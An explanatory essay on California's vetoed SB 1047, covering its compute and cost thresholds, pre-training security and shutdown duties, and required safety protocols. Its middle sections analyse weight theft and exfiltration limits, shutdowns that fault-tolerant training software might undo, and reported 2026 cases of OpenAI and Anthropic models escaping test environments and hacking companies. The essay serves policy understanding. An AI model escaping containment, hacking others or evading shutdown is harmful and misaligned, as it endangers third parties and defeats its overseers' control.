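# California SB 1047: safety protocols before training and the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

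## What SB 1047 was and which models it covered

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and accidents. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol (the technical and organizational rules it would follow), protect the model against theft, and have the means to shut it down. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect.

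The Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, would have enforced SB 1047 by suing in civil court. The Attorney General could have sought civil penalties, which are money a court orders a violator to pay the state without a criminal conviction, and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The bill's final text took its central standard, "reasonable care", from negligence law, the branch of injury law under which a person who harms somebody by failing to take reasonable care owes that person compensation.

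### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside groups that promote it. Wiener's office names three sponsors in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors.

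The legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August, five times in each house, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes on 29 August by 30 to 9. These vote counts come from BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The text that both houses passed, called the enrolled bill, reached the governor on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting among other things that it singled out models by their size and cost.

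Opposition to the bill grew as it moved through committees. No member voted against it in any of its three Senate committees, but the Assembly committees voted 8–0, 9–1 and then 11–3. The 11–3 vote took place on 15 August, the day Wiener announced the amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists about forty organizations that had registered support by June, most of them AI safety groups and small technology firms, along with the California council of the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, offered its support only if the legislature amended the bill. The opponents were mostly trade associations,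 including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI also opposed the bill, as did the researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

Much of the argument was about scope. The California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the bill should have regulated high-risk applications rather than the technology itself, and that developers would face liability for uses they could not foresee or block. The Chamber of Progress expected models built on existing ones to get special treatment, which would entrench the largest companies. The committee's staff thought the requirements "not onerous", mainly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. How far that holds depends on the bill's definitions, which assume some knowledge of how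 models are made.

### How developers make a large model

A large AI model is software that gets its abilities from examples instead of hand-written rules. It consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that set how strongly each unit in a network affects the next. Training means adjusting these numbers to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they refine the model, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Between rounds of post-training, they evaluate the model by testing what it can do and whether it behaves as they intend. At release,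 they either keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

Possession of a model's weights matters most for safety law, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, copy and fine-tune the model without the developer's help. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

The size of a training run is usually measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the pre-training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives the same figure (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25). A developer can use this rule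 to estimate the size of a run before starting it.

### Covered models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets out its definitions in section 22602. Until 1 January 2027, a newly trained model was a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A model was also covered if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

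President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already used the figure of 10^26, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) pointed out. The firm added that no existing model reached it, though people expected the next generation to. In June 2024 the Assembly committee put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, released in July, reached 38 percent of it.

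Turning operations into dollars takes two steps. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so the developer first needs to know how many operations a chip really performs in a second. Chips never reach their theoretical peak in a large run, because they wait for memory and for one another. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 38 to 43 percent of peak as the range for the Llama 3.1 training on Nvidia's H100 chips. The peak for that chip is a little under 10^15 operations per second, so an effective rate of 4 × 10^14 is a fair round number. A run at the threshold then takes

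10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, computing costs about $139 million, which is above the bill's cost threshold. At $1.40, it costs about $97 million, which is below the threshold, so the bill would not have covered the same model. The cost reaches the threshold at $1.44 per chip-hour. These prices are illustrative, as are those in the table, which applies the same arithmetic to runs of other sizes.

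| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $1.40 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | $53 million | $37 million | No, too few operations |
| New model just above the threshold | slightly over 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | $97 million | Only at the higher price |
| New model at twice the threshold | 2 × 10^26 | 139 million | $278 million | $194 million | Yes |
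| Fine-tune of a covered model | 3 × 10^25 | 21 million | $42 million | $29 million | Yes (the limit is $10 million) |

A new model trained with exactly 10^26 operations was not covered, whatever it cost, because the count had to be greater than that. For fine-tunes, the wording was "equal to or greater than". The cost threshold could determine whether a new model near the operations threshold was covered. But a fine-tune large enough to pass the operations test would also have passed the $10 million test, unless chips rented for less than about 48 cents an hour.

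The duties applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model", when neither the operation count nor the cost could be measured. The developer had to forecast the operations from the planned size of the model and amount of data, and then forecast the chip-hours from the efficiency it hoped to reach. The second forecast can affect the cost as much as the price per chip-hour does. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $111 million if the chips work at 38 percent of peak and about $98 million at 43 percent. The phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer" gave developers some protection if they made an honest error about cost, but on a natural reading it did not extend to the operation count. The legislature also wrote no rule for a developer that planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then continued past 10^26 because it liked the results.

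From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the two operation thresholds by regulation. The Assembly committee had wanted the thresholds to be adjustable because it thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of great harm, while models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The European Union had chosen 10^25 for a comparable rule. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. If computing became cheaper, models of a given size would therefore have dropped out of the law, and the committee acknowledged that only new legislation could have brought them back.

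A count of training operations also misses part of what makes a model capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used while the model is running. The bill did not count the latter. It is less clear whether it counted post-training, because it referred to the computing power used to train a model without defining where "initial training" ends.

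### Derivatives and developers

The Assembly committee noticed that, under an earlier version of the bill, a company could train a model, copy it unaltered to different hardware and treat the copy as an exempt "derivative". The enrolled bill closed this loophole by regulating each "covered model derivative" as well as the original model. The term applied to unmodified copies of a covered model, copies changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning (such as being given access to new tools), copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

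The last of these applied only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which at $2 per chip-hour buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. Read literally, a cheaper fine-tune produced neither a new covered model nor, by that clause, a derivative. Yet cheap fine-tunes can change a model considerably. The Assembly committee cited guidance from OpenAI that behavior starts to shift after 50 to 100 examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with a reported 13 trillion for the original training of GPT-4. The June text had no cost condition here, and the gap looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate choice. A court might well have applied the act to cheaper fine-tunes anyway, since it was to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

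It is harder to say whether models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, counted as derivatives. Every kind of derivative in the bill was a copy, but a student has its own weights, so it is not a copy of the larger model in any ordinary sense.

The "developer" was the person or company that performed the initial training of a covered model, or that fine-tuned one above the threshold. Suppose company A trains a covered model and publishes the weights. Company B fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations, spending about $56 million, and becomes the developer of a new covered model with the full set of duties. Company C fine-tunes it with 10^25 operations, spending about $14 million. C is not a developer because its model is only a derivative, and A's duty to take care against unreasonable risks extends to that derivative. The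 committee doubted that this was workable, because A would be responsible for the safety of its model even after others fine-tuned it with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. Morgan Lewis read the bill as applying to A wherever it had its headquarters, as long as it offered its services in California.

### Critical harm

The precautions had a single object, which was to prevent "critical harm". The California Legislature listed four kinds, and in each a covered model or derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it:

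- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct results in death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
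- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill set a minimum dollar amount for damage but did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties" or define "materially enable". Ordinary failures of AI products, such as a biased hiring tool or a defamatory answer, were far less severe than the harms the bill addressed.

Three exclusions narrowed the list of harms. The first removed harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or derivative. Harm from a model repeating a chemistry textbook, for example, would not count. An earlier draft had asked whether the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee objected that this test might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife just as easily.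 The committee confined the exclusion to information, but still worried about facts that were online only because another advanced AI had put them there. The final wording partly addressed this concern by no longer treating information from another covered model as public, though information from a smaller AI system still counted.

The second exclusion applied when a covered model was combined with other software and "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to do the harm. An example would be an attack program that uses a covered model only to translate its menus. The third excluded harms not caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. This seems to have added little, since a harm that a covered model materially enabled can nearly always be traced to someone having created the model.

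## What a developer had to do before training, and where that stage ended

Section 22603(a) of the enrolled bill listed eight things a developer had to do "before beginning to initially train a covered model". Five concerned the safety and security protocol, which the developer had to write, follow, keep, review and publish. The other three were to protect against theft and misuse, provide the capability for a full shutdown, and take "other appropriate measures". Subdivisions (b) and (c) added duties that applied before the developer put the model to practical use or released it.

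The deadline for a new model was the start of pre-training, when the weights are still arbitrary numbers and the model can do nothing useful. For a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model above the bill's threshold, the deadline was the start of fine-tuning, which also counted as initial training under the definition of "developer". That company had an easier task because it could test the original model before deciding what protections the new one needed.

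No developer could have finished all eight tasks before training began, because an annual review has to wait a year and nobody can protect derivatives that do not exist yet. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August 2024 text, describes the list as applying "prior to and during training". This seems to be the only workable reading, and it means a developer needed its arrangements in place on the first day of training and had to maintain them from then on.

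The bill's wording left it unclear whether a partly trained model was protected. If a thief copied the weights two-thirds of the way through a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the stolen model would have had 8 × 10^25 operations of training, so on a literal reading it would not yet be a covered model. The legislature can hardly have meant to leave it unprotected, because the duty to secure the model began before training did.

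### Protection against theft and misuse

SB 1047 required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe changes to it after training. The protections had to suit the risks of the particular model, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these as adversaries with great expertise and resources who combine several methods of attack, such as hacking, physical entry and deception. It said they typically aim to establish themselves in an organization's systems and steal information or do damage. Security specialists mostly use the term for hacking groups that work for governments, but the bill's definition did not mention governments.

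Theft matters because many safeguards are in the weights themselves or in closely attached layers. A thief could remove these safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version of the model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. The developer could not shut that version down.

When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described what protecting weights involves. It used more than 100 controls, meant to stop an intruder at every step from first entry to removing the weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, and company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. Weights are so large that copying them out takes time and creates unusual traffic, which gives the company a chance to notice and block it.

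Some arithmetic shows how much time such a limit can buy. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight and an outbound limit of 10 megabits (10^7 bits) per second, copying them takes

(405 × 10^9 × 16) ÷ 10^7 = 648,000 seconds, or 7.5 days.

At a gigabit per second, copying the weights takes less than two hours. A thief who first compressed them to 4 bits each, losing some quality, would need just under two days at the lower rate. These rates are illustrative. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed.

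Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so they may have fallen short of what the bill required. Stopping a state is much harder. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a scale on which level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 stops a nation-state that has made the company its priority target. The speaker adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. *AI Security Priorities* ranks defense against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. But the bill required only "reasonable" protections, so a developer would not have broken the law simply because a foreign intelligence service stole its weights.

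It would have been hard to tell from industry practice what counted as reasonable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The bill required developers to consider guidance from standard-setting bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST did not publish a draft on the subject until July 2026. In that draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own.

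Their draft also shows why a training run is hard to protect. Hardware in the largest data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers save the model's state often. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, is another copy to guard. Some developers spread a single run over several data centers, and attackers can try to intercept the traffic between them. Capping outbound data is also harder when training itself sends large volumes between sites. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders, along with employees, contractors and administrators, because agents work autonomously inside the company's systems.

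### The capability for a full shutdown

The developer also had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative the developer controlled. The bill did not define "promptly". It also did not limit this duty with the word "reasonable", as it had limited the cybersecurity duty, so a developer without a working shutdown would have been in breach however careful it had otherwise been.

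Shutting down a model is harder for a large developer than stopping one program on one server, because the developer may be running the model for customers, for its own staff and in several experiments at once, on both its own machines and rented ones. It would have needed a current list of every copy and a way to reach each one. It would also have had to override its own safeguards against interruption, because training systems are built to survive failures. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, the software detects a failed chip or a hung process and restarts the lost work without halting the run. Unless the shutdown reached that software, the system might treat it as another fault and recover. A developer that rented its chips could have gotten help from their owner, since the bill required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down such a customer's resources.

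The bill let developers decide when to shut a model down, but they had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in their protocol and then follow it as written. When carrying out a shutdown, they also had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company relied on the model to balance its grid, for example, a shutdown without warning could cause some of the damage the bill was meant to prevent. The developer might stop other uses first and give the power company time to switch to a backup.

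Opponents objected most to what the shutdown duty seemed to mean for open models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would not build on a model its maker could disable, and that academic and public-sector research would suffer most. The bill's text of early June 2024 gave some support to this concern. It defined a full shutdown to include copies on machines belonging to any operator of a computing cluster, which could have covered a start-up running the model on rented servers. An exception for models under standard licenses was meant to protect such users, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

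The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition later that month. Its version excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown into their hardware instead of the model. The enrolled bill applied the same limit to the covered model itself. By then Li's objection was wrong about downloaded weights. Brookings, a think tank, lists the scope of this "kill switch" among the points that opponents misrepresented. The objection still had some merit for businesses that use a model through its developer's servers, though a developer can cut off those customers without any law.

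The narrower definition also limited the shutdown of an open model to the developer's own copies, so the useful decision was the one made before release.

### Other appropriate measures

The last item in subdivision (a) required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill gave no examples. Before training, a developer might have removed detailed material on pathogens from the data or built an isolated network for later testing.

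This catch-all would have mattered for a model that escapes by itself. The cybersecurity duty concerned people who access a model without permission, misuse it or tamper with it, and reading it to cover such an escape is a strain. The legislature had that possibility in mind, because its list of reportable safety incidents includes the "escape" of model weights and autonomous behavior that no user requested. But subdivision (a) did not expressly require developers to confine a model during training and testing, so that duty would have had to come from the catch-all or the developer's own protocol.

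The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists the catch-all "other measures" among the steps before deployment, while the enrolled text puts them before training. The difference matters because a developer can use test results to choose measures before deployment but has to rely on a forecast before training.

### The case for acting before training

A law could have imposed these duties only at release, when the developer has a finished model to examine. Supporters of imposing them earlier had three main reasons, each open to challenge.

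Model weights can be stolen before a company releases anything. The final checkpoint of a run is as useful to a thief on the day training ends as it is months later, so a duty that started at release would not cover the time in between. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, observes that training tends to take place on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control. Serving a model to customers spreads the same weights over rented chips and shared data centers in many places. On that evidence, weights are more exposed after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, as of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. Neither point shows that theft during training is unlikely enough to ignore, because companies do not always discover or announce a theft, and runs spread over several sites are less self-contained than the clusters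 *CloakLM* describes. The comparison does suggest that security before training should have been the start of a longer effort, which is how the bill treated it.

A model can also do harm while its developer is testing it. In 2024 this was mostly a prediction, but in July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked another company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaping internal tests and hacking companies. The Center's sister organization sponsored SB 1047, but the events are not in dispute.

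These escapes are good evidence for rules that apply before release, but weaker evidence for rules that apply before training, because a developer could in principle finish a model, lock it away, and build its containment before testing it. In practice, developers test between rounds of post-training, so a deadline at the end of training would come after much of the testing. A deadline at the first test of a dangerous capability would fit this argument better than the one in the bill, though it would be harder to define.

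The third reason is that some controls are expensive or slow to add. Guo and Tomlinson recommend building security into a data center from the beginning because repairs cost more later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years, while coordinated effort could deliver other improvements fairly quickly. This is a reason to act early, but not a reason to set the deadline at the start of training, since a developer that had not considered its building's security by then would already be years late. Anthropic's history suggests that a well-prepared company can add faster controls between training and release. It chose its stricter standard in the lead-up to releasing Claude Opus 4, and could do so because it had begun considering the change when it launched an earlier model. The bill's deadline would have made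 the most difference to companies that had not prepared.

The main objection to this approach was that nobody knows what a model can do before it exists. The objection was strongest against the "limited duty exemption," which the bill offered until the legislature removed it in June 2024. A developer qualified for the exemption if it could give reasonable assurance, before training, that its model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that this required companies to certify safety before they had begun testing. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test its model to qualify but could not train the model until it had qualified.

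The last step of that argument was mistaken, because the exemption was optional and a developer that could not claim it could still train the model under the bill's ordinary duties. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before "it exists", and thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models entirely. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to prepare for risk, even one that predicted there would be none.

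This answered most of the objection, because a developer can build a shutdown system or require two people to approve access without knowing how capable the model will be. But security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", and the right level depends on what a thief would gain by stealing the model. Elaborate defenses against foreign governments would be wasted on a model no better than public ones, and ordinary corporate security would be too little for one that could design weapons. A developer could estimate the model's capabilities from smaller models of the same design, or prepare several levels of protection and move up as test results came in. The bill allowed this, since it tied protections to risk and required the developer to reevaluate them every year.

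Waiting for a finished model would have reduced the uncertainty without ending it. Brookings notes that it is difficult to bring out everything a frontier model can do. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if abilities jump suddenly.

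Jess Miers, legal counsel at the Chamber of Progress, objected that developers would have to invest heavily in compliance long before they knew whether their products were viable. That is true, but developers take the same risk when they pay for training. The bill's cost thresholds limited it to companies ready to spend a large sum on computing power without knowing how the result would turn out. How much security would have added to that sum depends on how much protection "reasonable" required. The bill never took effect, so there are no estimates that would settle the question.

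### Where the pre-training stage ended

The next group of duties applied before a developer used a covered model or derivative for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, except where needed to comply with state or federal law. They also applied before the developer made the model available for commercial, public or "foreseeably public" use. A company could therefore reach this stage through internal use, without releasing anything.

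Section 22603(b) set out four steps:

- assess whether the model is "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record the tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm;
- take reasonable care to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people can trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, back to it.

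One way to take the last step would be to log what an agent does. This would be much harder with published weights, because anyone running a copy can turn the logging off.

Section 22603(c) prohibited using or releasing the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This test differed from the assessment in (b), which covered the model's capabilities. A developer could find that its model was able to help with a cyberattack, add safeguards that reduced the risk enough, and then lawfully release it. Subdivision (c) also did not mention reasonable care, so on its face, a developer that had taken every sensible precaution still could not release a model that remained unreasonably risky.

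The prohibition was narrower and vaguer in earlier drafts. The text of early June 2024 told developers to "refrain from initiating the commercial, public, or widespread use" of a dangerous model. The Assembly committee checked the dictionary definition of "refrain" and worried that the word might only require a developer to try not to release the model. The committee's amendments plainly prohibited use, but only commercial or public use, even though developers had to assess the model before any use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noticed this gap in July and wrote that the effect on companies using models in-house was unclear. The enrolled bill closed the gap by applying the same boundary to the assessment and the prohibition.

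### Three cases at the boundary

Suppose a company had finished training a covered model but had not announced it, and its engineers wanted to use it to write code for the company's products. That use was neither training nor evaluation, so even though no customer could reach the model, the company had to complete the steps in (b) first, and (c) prohibited the use if the risk was unreasonable.

The answer changes if the model writes code only for its own further training, because that use relates exclusively to the training of the covered model. Most real projects would have mixed purposes, which the word "exclusively" rules out. A company's training software usually serves several models, and engineers often test a new model for faults on work they need done anyway. To stay within the exception, a company would have needed to keep test assignments separate from ordinary work and record which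 was which.

In the next case, the company uses the unreleased model to write millions of worked examples for training its successor. The bill referred to the training of "the covered model", which most naturally means the model in use and not its successor, so (b) and (c) applied. A company could argue that the legislature wanted to leave research alone and that producing text inside a closed data center puts nobody at risk. The lack of risk would help the company under (c), which allowed low-risk uses, but the company would still have to do the assessment in (b). The legislature is also unlikely to have seen this use as harmless by definition, because the protocol had to address the danger that a model could help create another covered model. If the company instead fine-tuned the same model on its own outputs, below the threshold for a new covered model, the exception would probably have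 applied.

The hardest of these cases is an evaluation with live internet access. A company connects its model to the open internet to test realistically whether it can break into computer systems. Evaluation is the sole purpose, but the exception to (b) and (c) covered only "reasonable evaluation", so the method also had to be reasonable. The state could argue that the test fell outside the exception if an isolated copy of the internet would have answered the question nearly as well, or if nobody with the means to stop the model was watching it. If that argument succeeded, the company would have used the model without a completed assessment, and perhaps breached the prohibition too.

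The company could fairly answer that it cannot assess a model's ability before testing it. A court that demanded the results of (b) before allowing the test would be requiring the impossible, much as the old exemption did. A sensible court would probably have looked at the order of the company's steps. A company would have had a strong case if it began in isolation, used what it learned to decide on wider access, and opened only the connections it needed, but not if it gave an untested model full access on the first day. Even a reasonable evaluation remained subject to the duties in (a), including the ability to shut the model down. If the model escaped in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, the company had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

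### Duties that fitted unreleased models badly

The legislature extended subdivisions (b) and (c) to internal use but did not adjust all the related duties to match. Some still depended on commercial or public use, which a company's private model might never have.

| Duty in section 22603 | When it applied | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown, protocol and other measures (a) | From before training | Applied |
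| Assessment and safeguards (b), and prohibition (c) | Before use beyond training and evaluation, or before release | Applied |
| Yearly reevaluation (d) and, from 2026, yearly audit (e) | Every year | Applied |
| Incident reports (g) | Within 72 hours | Applied |
| First statement of compliance (h) | Within 30 days after first such use or release | Applied |
| Annual statement of compliance (f) | While in, or available for, commercial or public use | Uncertain |
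| Keeping the protocol, test records and audit reports (a), (b), (e) | While available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use, plus five years | No clear period |

In a statement of compliance, a senior officer had to tell the Attorney General what critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and how likely the protocol was to be insufficient to prevent them. A company that began using a model internally had to send a statement within 30 days. Whether it had to send another the next year depended on the meaning of "commercial use". A business that uses a model to write its products is arguably using it commercially, in which case the annual duty continued. If "commercial" meant offering the model to customers, the Attorney General would have received only the first statement, however much the model or its uses changed.

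The record-keeping rules were harder to apply to a model that stayed in-house. They required a developer to keep records for as long as the model was "made available" for commercial, public or foreseeably public use, plus five years. A company that only uses a model itself is hard to describe as making it available. A court could have held that the period never began, so the company could discard its test results as soon as it had recorded them. The court could also have inferred a duty to keep them while the model was in use, since the yearly audit would make little sense without them, but it would have had to supply the end date itself. The duty to keep test results would have been least certain for a company that trained a model, got worrying results and decided not to release it.

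## What the safety and security protocol had to contain

The safety and security protocol was a company's own set of rules for its covered models. SB 1047 listed the subjects the protocol had to cover and required the company to follow it, but let the company decide most of the rules. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the bill didn't prescribe a particular way to secure a model or shut it down.

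The California Legislature defined a "safety and security protocol" in section 22602(o) by two conditions. First, a company had to use the protocol to manage the risks of developing and operating its covered models and their derivatives "across their life cycle", including the risk that its models would lead to new derivatives. A plan that ended at release would not have qualified. Second, the protocol had to make compliance with it a condition of training the model, operating it, possessing it or giving outsiders access to it.

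Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that a joke protocol could have met this definition. One that announced the company's contempt for safety would have counted, as long as it also told everybody to obey it. The substantive requirements were in section 22603(a)(3), which listed nine things, (A) to (I), that a "written and separate" protocol had to do. The legislature did not explain what the protocol had to be separate from. The phrase probably meant that a company could not collect scattered passages from its security manual and terms of service and call them a protocol. It is less likely to have meant that every model needed its own document, because the definition refers to "covered models" in the plural.

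### A plan that an outsider could check

Item (A) required protections and procedures that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care if the developer carried them out successfully. It applied to the written plan, so a developer that wrote an adequate plan but carried it out carelessly would have satisfied item (A) but broken the separate duty to follow it. The plan also had to cover making the model as well as releasing it, because the duty was to avoid "producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

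Under item (B), the protocol had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the company "or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. An invented clause shows what would probably have passed:

> Before anyone outside the evaluation team uses the finished model, the team will test it on the 400 virology questions in Annex 2, using a version that does not refuse them. If the model answers more than 240 correctly, nobody will widen access until the filters in Annex 3 have blocked at least 4,950 of the 5,000 test requests in Annex 4 and the head of security has signed the result.

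An auditor with the annexes and the test logs could quickly work out whether the company had obeyed this clause. Nobody could do that with the following one:

> We will test our models rigorously for dangerous capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards before wider release.

A vague clause does not specify a test, which results would matter, or who decides. The bill often used the word "appropriate", but a company's protocol would have had to do more than repeat the word.

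A rule could satisfy item (B) without being any good. A limit of 240 correct answers, for example, might be far too high, which would be a failure under item (A). Precise rules are also easy to break by accident. If the filters block 4,949 requests and the company goes ahead anyway, it has breached its protocol, although one more blocked request would have made almost no difference to safety. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible. The bill discouraged this by letting a court consider the protocol's quality, and how it compared with other protocols from developers of similarly powerful models, when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

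Such rules are difficult to write. In a July 2024 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

Item (C) required a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether the covered model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The procedure could take safeguards into account "as appropriate". If customers could reach a model only through the company's servers, it would make sense to test the model with its filters on and see whether people could get around them. If the company planned to publish the weights, the filters should count for little, because anyone could remove them. Derivatives were harder to test because other people would make most of them later, so the company could only build some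 likely examples itself.

Under item (D), the protocol had to describe in detail how the testing assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. A useful description would state who tries to modify the model, for how long and with how much computing power. The California Legislature's April 2024 text went further, requiring the procedure to incorporate modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities" and a "reasonable margin for safety". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed both requirements in June, which left companies free to use their own staff for this work.

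### Models that modify or create other models

Item (E) concerned AI systems that help to build AI systems. The protocol had to describe in detail how the testing addressed the possibility that a covered model or derivative could be used to make post-training modifications, or to create "another covered model", in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill did not specify who would be using the model. The wording fits an engineer who uses it as an assistant, and probably also a model that does most of the work alone.

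A model might know little virology and pass every test for biological risk, yet be able to prepare data, write training code and run a fine-tuning job. A user with no machine-learning skill could then ask it to turn a copy of itself into a virology specialist. Item (D) would have required the company to examine how dangerous such a specialist could be. Item (E) would also have required it to consider how far the model enabled people to create a specialist they could not have made themselves.

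A covered model that is harmless itself may still do much of the work of designing and training another covered model that is larger and harmful. Tests of its knowledge of weapons or hacking would reveal little about this ability. The company would have had to measure, for example, how much faster its researchers complete a fixed set of experiments with the model's help, or whether the model can finish a small training project by itself.

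Item (E) did not forbid any of this. A company could have used one covered model to build the next, provided that its testing addressed this use and its protections were adequate. The item also did not cover a user who got a covered model to train a small, specialized biology model from scratch. "Another covered model" meant one above the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, and a post-training modification had to be a change to a covered model or derivative. The company might still have had to consider such a use under item (C), because the covered model could have materially enabled the resulting harm.

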